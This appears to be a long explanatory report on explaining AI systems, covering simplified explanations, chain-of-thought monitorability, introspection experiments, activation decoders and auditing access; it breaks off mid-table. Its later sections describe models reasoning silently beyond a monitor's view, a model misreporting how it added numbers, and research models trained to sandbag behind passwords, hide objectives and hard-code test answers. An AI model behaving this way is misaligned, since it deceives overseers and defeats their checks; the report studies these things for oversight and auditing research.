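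Some philosophers hold that something is an explanation only if it gives somebody understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding takes both an explanation and something further that depends on the person, so people can explain what they can't understand. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "explanation", but it has practical consequences. Under their usage, a list of fifty million weights could satisfy a law that required only an "explanation" of a decision.

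Their definition doesn't say what makes one explanation easier to understand than another. One popular answer is length. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin claimed that comprehension is compression, and Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, discuss how far he was right. Their main example is Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. The total length of such a description is

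L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the length of the model, here Kepler's laws, and L(D|M) is the length of whatever the data contain that the model doesn't predict. The standard account of the 6502 is short for a similar reason, since one description of a one-digit adder serves for every copy on the chip.

A stenographer who copied Brahe's tables in shorthand would compress them without learning anything about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding. They think that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts relate, one that makes new cases less surprising, and that compression follows because people don't need to store separately what they can predict.

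The description with the fewest basic terms isn't always the easiest to use. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single symbol, ↑, that means "not both", but "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which few people would want to reason with.

Queloz and Beckmann also suggest why neural networks are so hard to understand. People favour a few simple principles because they have to remember their models of the world, demonstrate them to others to earn trust, and teach them. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face these constraints, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Their argument is a reason to expect difficulty in general, but we can't infer from it how hard a given network will be to understand. Recent studies of neurons have found more order than the argument might lead one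 to expect.

### Simple explanations that are partly false

Simplifying an explanation usually means leaving things out, and sometimes means including things that aren't true. For example, using LIME on the XOR network near (0.2, 0.2) would give the formula y = x1 + x2. This is exactly right when the inputs add up to less than 1. Above that, raising an input lowers the output, so the formula is wrong even about the direction of the effect.

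Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object to explanations that aren't faithful to how a system reaches its outputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls one version of this the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, a formula used to explain a model computes something quite different from the model and sometimes gives different answers, so it is misleading and can't be a genuine explanation.

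Fleisher replies that scientists learn a lot from idealised models that misrepresent their subject. Physicists, for example, often treat the molecules of a gas as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but it helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Fleisher thinks a simplified model of a neural network can help us understand the network in the same way.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give for their decisions. A judge might explain a light sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful, and nobody would expect the judge to describe the underlying brain activity. Zerilli argues that citing a system's beliefs and aims in a similar way is often enough for assessing whether an automated decision was justified, provided the explanation also tracks how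 the system behaves.

Both defences work only if people know where the simplification applies. Physicists know that their simple picture of a gas fails at high pressure, and someone who knows that y = x1 + x2 holds only for sums below 1 also has a useful approximation. But someone who has heard only that raising x1 raises the output has a false belief about the network, and could not tell from the formula that it is false.

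Some false explanations aren't idealisations. For example, the explanation that h3 determines whether to flip x2 gives correct outputs, but changing h3 has no effect over any range of inputs.

Zerilli's argument also covers only explanations meant to justify a decision, and he treats controlling or improving the system as a separate aim. The asthma case Lipton discusses shows how an explanation can serve one aim without serving the other. A model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because such patients had received more aggressive treatment. "The patient has asthma" would correctly explain why the model gave a low risk score. But a hospital would also need to know about the treatment, or it might use the score to give asthma patients less of the care that had protected them.

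### Can people predict the model?

If an explanation helps people understand a model, it should also help them predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two ways to test this, which it credits to Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. The counterfactual version is usually the better test, because in the forward version the explanation may reveal the output.

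*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether people could predict a language model's answers to counterfactual versions of yes-or-no questions. For example, a participant might see the model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer about a sports car. Participants made predictions with and without an explanation written by the model. The human study used GPT-4 and 50 questions, each with seven altered versions, and people predicted more accurately with explanations.

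Hong and Roth also used two AI models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. It made little difference whether the model had reasoned step by step or justified its answer afterwards.

These gains don't show that anyone learned how the model works. If the explanation mentions a cheetah's top speed, a reader can use that fact to answer the question about the sports car and assume the model will do the same. The AI judges also had to decide whether they could infer the new answer from the original, so some of their gain may have come from attempting more predictions.

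The results also depended on how Hong and Roth changed the questions. When the new question included extra facts, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. That left less room for an explanation to help.

AI judges are cheaper than human judges but add another problem because they can predict a model's answers without using the explanations, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* notes. For example, a judge that knows the answer to a question may predict that the model will give the same answer, regardless of the explanation.

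*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a different kind of stand-in: a second model, with the same architecture as the first, trained to predict the first model's outputs with the help of explanations. The paper treats the resulting score as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people, because earlier work found a correlation between the two. But replacing a person with a network changes V, the set of permitted readers. A network might use a list of important words well even if a person finds it baffling, so such results still need checking with people.

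### Making the system simpler instead

Another approach is to build systems that need less explaining. According to Fleisher, Rudin argues that for many tasks a decision tree or a linear model is about as accurate as a neural network, and that people should use the simpler model for those tasks. Many developers believe that neural networks are much more accurate for some tasks, such as recognising images and translating.

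Simple models can also mislead. Lipton points out that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Anyone can read the weight, but it's easy to draw the wrong conclusion from it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the neural network but forced it to be simple. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had just a few connections.

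The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance acceptable. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

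The circuit for closing quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the closing mark belongs.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average to a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0. In ten pieces of text, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in forty pieces of text, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is below that threshold.

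Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the gains in Hong and Roth's study, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a failure.

In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, this kind of training adds a pressure towards simple models that ordinary training lacks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary networks. It also counts the weights set to zero as trivially interpretable. A zero can be informative because it rules out a connection, as it did for h3, so counting zeros need not inflate the total.

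Gao and colleagues call these sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. At a given size, sparser networks are less capable. Larger networks can be both more capable and more interpretable, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

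Researchers might get around the extra computation that sparse networks require by training one alongside an existing ordinary network, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The sparse network could then serve as a readable substitute. The results so far are preliminary, and Rudin's objection would apply again unless researchers could show that the substitute works the same way as the original.

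### Whether people can understand everything a network learns

Sparse training would be of limited use if people could not understand some of what networks learn, however it was presented. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view *explanatory optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and good explanations.

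The view would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, which no explanation could put into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for it, but they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true.

One argument for explanatory optimism draws on a result about computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But this comparison offers limited support, because simulating a system doesn't require understanding it. A patient person with enough paper can already calculate the output of any network, and an exact simulation of the 6502 microprocessor did not by itself explain how the chip works.

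The case against optimism about understanding complex systems goes back at least to David Marr. Zerilli recounts that in 1977 Marr thought some abilities depend on many processes acting at once, and that no description of how those processes interact is simpler than the interaction itself. If such a system is complex enough, nobody can hope to understand it fully. Zerilli puts both deep neural networks and human beings in this category.

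A network that does well on new data must have found some regularities. But a description of it can be much shorter than the data and still be far too long for a person to understand. For example, the pruned description of the one-layer language model still had about 50 million virtual weights.

The successes so far are weak evidence for optimism, because most of them involve tasks that people already know how to do, such as matching brackets. The networks that multiply group elements are a slightly better test, since it took three teams to find an account that fitted many of them. A stronger test would be to find a network that uses a method no person knew, and then see whether people could learn to use it.

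The weak form could also be true without being enough for someone worried about safety, since the part people can't understand might include the behaviour that matters most. The strong form is hard to test because nobody has yet defined the class of intelligences it covers. Even a long failure to understand a network wouldn't refute the strong form, since the 6502 microprocessor also looked baffling when studied with neuroscientists' methods, although its designers had understood it from the start.

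## Explanations written by an AI system, about itself or another

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work out each of their small circuits by hand. An AI system can write an explanation in ordinary English in seconds. The explanation may be the reasoning a model writes before it answers, its reply when someone asks how it got an answer, or a second model's translation of the first one's activations. All three are easy to read, but whether they give the reader access to the workings depends on how the text is connected to the computation, which nobody can judge from how well it is written.

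### Reasoning that comes before the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Asked for 17 × 26, a model might write that 17 × 6 is 102 and 17 × 20 is 340, then add those written products to get 442. Researchers call such text a chain of thought. Used this way, the text is one of the system's workings, an intermediate result that later steps depend on, much as y depends on h1 and h2. Attention blocks also pass along activations from earlier positions, which can carry information that the model never wrote down.

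People also read the text as a report of why the model gave its answer. Suppose a model writes that it recommends a loan because the applicant's income is steady. If deleting that sentence would change the answer, the sentence is part of how the model reached it, but the applicant's name might still have mattered more. It therefore takes separate tests to find out whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text is complete.

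Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. They cut it short, replace it with filler or insert a mistake, then let the model finish and see whether its answer changes. If someone changes 102 to 112 in the example and the model answers 452, it used the written number. An answer of 442 is harder to interpret, because the model either had the product from somewhere else or noticed the mistake. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever training they receive after learning to predict text.

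To test whether the text is complete, researchers need to know something it should reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced three kinds of test, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) runs six such tests on 12 models. In each test, a separate monitor reads the model's reasoning but not its final answer.

- *Intervention* tests add an outside influence, such as a hint at the answer to a science question or an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose. The monitor has to identify it.
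- *Process* tests concern the steps. The monitor has to say, for example, which theorems the model applied to a problem.
- *Outcome* tests concern what the model does next. The monitor predicts, for example, whether the model will claim to have finished a task or admit that it lacked the information.

When a model's explanation doesn't mention a hint it was given, the omission is evidence against the explanation only if the hint influenced the answer. If the model would have chosen the same answer anyway, it had no influence to report, so a researcher has to compare its answers with and without the hint.

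Reasoning can be incomplete even when the answer depends on every line of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the usual split between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with several levels of necessity, and compares these with what the monitor is trying to find out. In the loan example, the model might be unable to calculate the repayments without writing out the steps, but a name can sway it without any writing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which people tend to confuse. A model that writes "I'll just make the test pass" has given a monitor what it needs, even if the sentence is a poor account of how the model arrived at the plan.

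In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes written reasoning less useful to a monitor. They used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything, since a model that doesn't need the text can leave things out and still reason well. The second is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains. Reasoning without text improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, which means the model predicts text better. Control over the text can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and with training on model-generated text. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

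They call both measures imperfect, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* gives a reason to agree. Across its 12 models, the relation between following instructions about the reasoning and being easy to monitor varied with the instruction and the test. Also, a model that can work without writing out its reasoning may still write it all out. So the finding that larger models follow their steps more doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues. It concerns what models do with text they have written, while the OpenAI study measured what they can do without it.

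The trend seems real. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to reason silently, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. draganover adds that architecture can also increase this ability, and mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, had warned that overseeing models by reading their chains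 of thought might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Whether a system's written reasoning is part of its inner workings depends on the model and the task. A developer who establishes this for one model still has to test the next.

### Asking a model how it did something

Anthropic researchers found a model misdescribing its own work in a case simple enough to check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, which handles only the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest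 to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in that conversation and found the same two paths.

The tracing uses an approximate replacement for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also checked the last-digit feature by intervention. The feature is active in lists of academic references, where it helps predict the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

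They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped circuits that got sums right, whereas the explanations imitate those in the training text, and nothing required them to match the circuits. The schoolbook account still predicts the right answer to any sum, so it has behavioural but not explanatory faithfulness. People do something similar. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own mental processes, and others in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of a choice they had just made.

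A single account, whether right or wrong, doesn't show whether models can report on themselves. Suppose the XOR network came with a fixed line of text that said "I counted the inputs." The line would be true for the network that counts and false for the one that takes differences. Even for the counting network, it would be true only by luck, because nothing inside the network affects the text.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore uses four criteria for introspection from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The report has to be accurate. It has to be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The state has to influence the report internally, so a model that infers something is wrong from its own strange output doesn't qualify. And the report has to come from a representation *of* the state, rather than from the state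 turning directly into words. The printed line fails the grounding criterion in both networks.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Testing for grounding requires an internal state that the researcher knows about and the model couldn't guess from the conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey creates such a state through *concept injection*. The researcher takes a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

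Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injections in about 20% of trials, with almost no false positives, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports that there were no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. That control is impressive but small, since an actual false-positive rate as high as 3% would still produce 100 clean trials about one time in twenty. A 3% rate would matter if the states of interest are rare. With a 20% detection rate and a 3% false-positive rate, a "yes" is right 87% of the time if half of all conversations contain an injection, but only about 6% of the time if one in a hundred does. A "no" is weak evidence in both cases, because the models missed four out of five injections.

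A "yes" could also have causes other than introspection. The injection might disturb the model so that it says yes to anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026), which asked models about injections made earlier in the conversation, checked this with control questions whose right answer is always yes or always no. The injections shifted answers to these questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Injecting "bread" might also just make the model more likely to write about bread, in which case naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. Noticing an injection is better evidence, because the concept of bread has no direct connection to the idea of having a thought injected.

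The model might also detect only that something is odd. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a replication by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that open models could often detect an anomaly but then made up the concept. Other work suggests that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from something strange in their input. *Latent Introspection* finds information about which concept was injected, in both the models' answers and their activations, but only under some prompts. It leaves open whether noticing an injection and naming it use the same mechanism.

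*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rules out several of these explanations. It keeps the visible text the same and varies where in that text the injection happens, so the model can't infer the location from the words. The model's reports depended on internal information that it processed further before answering. An experiment that switched off part of this processing gave evidence against a direct route from the injected pattern to the answer. According to the study, noticing an anomaly may still be the first stage of this processing.

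A negative result needs a control as well, because a test that finds no introspection may be unable to detect it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* runs its procedure on a model that researchers had trained to report injections. The model scored a d′ of 5.15 on concepts it hadn't trained on. This measure compares hits with false alarms, and a model would score 5.15 by catching 99.5% of injections with false alarms in 0.5% of clean trials. A 20% hit rate with 1% false alarms would give about 1.5. So the procedure can detect the ability when a model has it, and training can evidently produce much more of it than the Claude models showed.

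These experiments make it hard to dismiss every self-report as imitation. But noticing a planted thought is much simpler than describing how one does arithmetic, which requires access to several steps and their order rather than to a single state. Lindsey also says it is unclear how the injection results carry over to more natural conditions.

### Labels for neurons and features

A second model can also write the explanations. The simplest kind is a label for a neuron or feature. A program collects passages that activate the neuron strongly, and a language model reads them and proposes a label. Another model then gets the label and some new passages, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

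A labeller that is shown only the strongest examples can go wrong even on the XOR network. The input that activates h1 most is (1, 1), so it might label h1 "both inputs are on". For the four inputs in order, that label predicts activations of 0, 0, 0, 1, while the real ones are 0, 1, 1, 2. The correlation is 0.82. The label "at least one input is on" predicts 0, 1, 1, 1 and also scores 0.82. The correct label, "the number of inputs that are on", scores 1. Two labels with different meanings can therefore get the same high score and both be wrong.

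The remedy is to also test labels on weak and moderate activations and on the neuron's effects. Tigges and colleagues did some of this by putting back into the network the activations that a description predicted.

### Decoders that turn activations into sentences

A decoder describes the activations directly, without using labels. One type, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies a version in which the oracle is a copy of the model being examined, with a small trained add-on. Researchers run the original model on some text, record its activations at one layer, and insert them into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions, where words would normally go. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know from the text.

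For that training, researchers can easily make up questions about what the text said. But they usually don't know what the model was planning, so they can't mark an answer about its plans right or wrong.

*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, get around this by needing no answer key. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, they consist of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation, h, into an English description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Its attempt, ĥ, is the state of one of its layers after it has read a fixed prompt containing the description, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Training reduces the squared distance |h − ĥ|², so a description earns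 its reward by carrying information about the activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (sum of |h − ĥ|²) / (sum of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the dictionary. It has the same weakness, because the score measures only reconstruction. On the hidden layer of the XOR network, with the four input combinations equally common, a verbaliser that reports only whether both inputs are on explains 76% of the variance, even though its description "not both" covers cases with output 0 and cases with output 1. A verbaliser that wrote "apple" when no inputs were on, "pear" for one and "plum" for two would score a perfect 1 if the reconstructor had learned the code.

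Real verbalisers are unlikely to drift that far. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers first train both halves on descriptions that another model wrote, so they start out using ordinary English. But this also teaches the verbaliser what a plausible description sounds like. If an activation encodes that a passage is about a medieval battle, the verbaliser might add from its own knowledge that the battle was Agincourt, because such passages often concern Agincourt. The added detail may even improve the reconstruction, since mentioning Agincourt also conveys the rest of the theme, and the reader can't tell which words came from the activation.

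*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a related decoder, built by Chalnev, identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. But ten yes-or-no facts are enough to tell 1,000 things apart, so a long description could succeed at this while getting a good deal wrong. Chalnev similarly concluded that the result mostly confirms that the loop from activation to text and back works. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

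*From Correlation to Cause* relays two findings from the Anthropic work about which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme are right more often than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions in the text are more reliable than those that appear once. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree reduces invented ones, but if the decoder makes the same error every time, such as mentioning Agincourt, the samples will agree and the error will remain.

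### An explainer that is itself opaque

One objection to these explanations is that the decoder that writes them is also a large network that nobody can follow step by step, so someone who reads its description has two opaque models to understand instead of one. If the first model needs explaining because it is opaque, so does the decoder, and a third model that explained the decoder would need a fourth to explain it.

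The regress starts only if we have to understand an explainer before we can trust it, and we don't require that elsewhere. Biologists used microscopes for some two hundred years before Ernst Abbe worked out, in the 1870s, how a microscope forms its image. Patients rely on radiologists without knowing how a radiologist's brain works. In both cases the trust rests on other checks, such as surgery that confirms what the radiologist saw on the scan. Lindsey and colleagues, who compare their tools to a microscope, also check what the tools show. They use the tracing to form a hypothesis, then suppress the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted.

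Researchers can check decoders in similar ways. They can plant a concept or train a secret into a model and see whether the decoder finds it, then run the decoder on a model with nothing planted and count false positives. They can test whether a linear probe does better on the same activations. They can also give a second reader only the visible text. If that reader produces the same description, the decoder may have inferred it from the topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes this comparison central because looking at activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations hold something the transcript doesn't, such as a trained-in secret.

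The comparison with instruments is weaker in other respects. A flaw in a lens tends to affect every specimen, so examining a known specimen will probably reveal it. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots for particular concepts, and an oracle with a blind spot for deception could pass every test about geography. A decoder is also less independent than a second doctor, because it usually starts as a copy of the model it describes and may share that model's gaps. Planted secrets are cases that somebody thought of in advance, and they may be easier to find than what a model picked up in training without anyone intending it.

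Passing these checks gives a reader what this report earlier called extraction, and only for the kinds of content the checks covered. Any other description is a hypothesis to test. Suppose a decoder reports that a coding assistant represents a test as failed while writing that every test passed. An engineer can look for the direction that carries this information, replace its value with one from a run where the test passed, and see whether the decoder's description and the assistant's behavior change. If only the description changes, the decoder has detected information present in the model, but the engineer still doesn't know why the assistant wrote that every test passed.

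## What auditors, users and people affected by a decision need to be given

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a machine learning system rated the applicant a high risk. The applicant wants to know what counted against her. A regulator wants to know whether the system marks people down for being born abroad, and an engineer correcting the system wants to know what to change. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to the others. Each person's task determines which of the system's workings are relevant and what it would mean to make them accessible.

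### Six roles around one loan

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and read its outputs, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are people whose personal data went into training, and examiners test, audit or investigate the system. One person can have several roles. For example, a driver who uses a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject. Roles can also be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment.

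Zednik adds the question that each person asks. Adapting Marr's levels, he separates *what* a system does (which outputs it gives for which inputs), *why* it does so (which regularity in the world it tracks), *how* it does so (the steps in between) and *where* (the hardware). For the loan, the roles and questions fit together like this:

| Person | Question | What answers it | What access lets them do |
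|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (a bank teller) | What do I enter, and what comes out? | The input and output variables and their formats | Enter an application correctly |
| Executor (back-office staff) | Why is this score high? | How the score relates to real financial risk | Decide whether to lend |
| Decision-subject (the applicant) | Why did I get this result? | The facts about the applicant that counted | Contest the decision, or change something |
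| Data-subject (an earlier borrower) | Which facts about me did the system learn from? | The personal records in the training data | Ask the bank to correct or delete them |
| Examiner (a regulator) | Why does the system score people this way, and is that lawful? | Learned associations, such as foreign birth with high risk | Identify discrimination and penalise it |
| Creator (a software engineer) | How does the system get from input to output, and where? | The variables in between, and the hardware | Change the system's behaviour |

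A teller who doesn't know that the system expects dates of birth in the order year, month, day will produce meaningless scores, and an explanation of the network's neurons wouldn't help. An engineer does need to know what happens inside the network. Zednik imagines that the network has learned a category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy" and places an applicant in it who was once the victim of a Ponzi scheme. An engineer who knows about that category can try to adjust it.

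Zednik points out that making the system transparent to several of these people means looking at the environment in which it learned and operates, rather than inside the system. His example is a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know this, but doesn't need to see the network's activations.

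The scheme is too simple in places. Zednik gives examiners a why-question, but a regulator may also need to know how the system reaches its scores. Grzankowski's two mortgage models reject the same applicants, but only one represents ethnicity. Data-subjects can have a how-question too. Tomsett and colleagues note that if a borrower has her records deleted, a neural network stays the same until somebody retrains it. A nearest-neighbour method, which compares each new applicant with stored past ones, changes at once. The borrower can't know what deletion would achieve without knowing which kind of model the bank uses.

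Needing an explanation does not settle whether someone should get it. A loan applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may fear that applicants who know this will manipulate their scores.

### Kinds of access for auditors

Examiners from outside a company depend on what the company lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the possibilities into four kinds:

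- *Black-box access* lets an auditor choose inputs and see the outputs.
- *Grey-box access* adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model gave to the words it might have written.
- *White-box access* covers all the weights and activations, and lets the auditor train the model further, which researchers call fine-tuning.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

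When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading systems worked mainly with black-box access. They objected that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors with this access miss unusual failures. These auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would do most to produce a harmful output, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and training records can reveal where a fault came from. For companies worried about theft, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

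*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum auditors need. An auditor who can query a system gets evidence about that system itself, can try new cases at will, and doesn't need to know how it is built. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough. Both reason mainly from what each kind of access makes possible, and researchers have since tried to measure how much that access helps.

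### Measuring what access is worth

One method is an auditing game, in which one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). According to the DeepMind report, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team that failed had neither the data nor the weights, so the result doesn't show that it failed for lack of the weights.

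Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead a detector.

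The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the activations. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, which is worse than chance. The probes detected a sandbagger across many tests, but the odd habits caused false alarms, and the investigators couldn't tell which readings to trust.

The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators' final score was still only two out of five. "White-box access" covers both reading activations and fine-tuning, but fine-tuning was more useful in this game. A developer could in principle let auditors fine-tune a model without handing over its weights. One team and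 ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate success rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time. At the end of each run, the agent could make ten guesses.

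With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no internal access and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools, which had the audited model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat, raised success to 58.0%.

Tools that used the activations had mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

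The agent also failed to understand relevant evidence it had extracted. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features in that model for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better investigator might have made more progress with the same features.

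*How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar unevenness in medical models with planted biases. Three white-box methods all helped an auditing agent find a bias about race, but steering the activations made the agent worse at finding a bias about age.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, examined when internal access is worth having. They trained detector networks for three auditing tasks and varied each detector's number of queries, its size, and its level of access to the audited model's internals. For manipulation and lies, the score is the chance that the detector ranks a dishonest answer above an honest one, so random guessing scores 0.50.

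| What the auditor asks | With outputs only | What internal access added |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | Quite accurate, given many queries and a large detector | Little: it cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger detectors |
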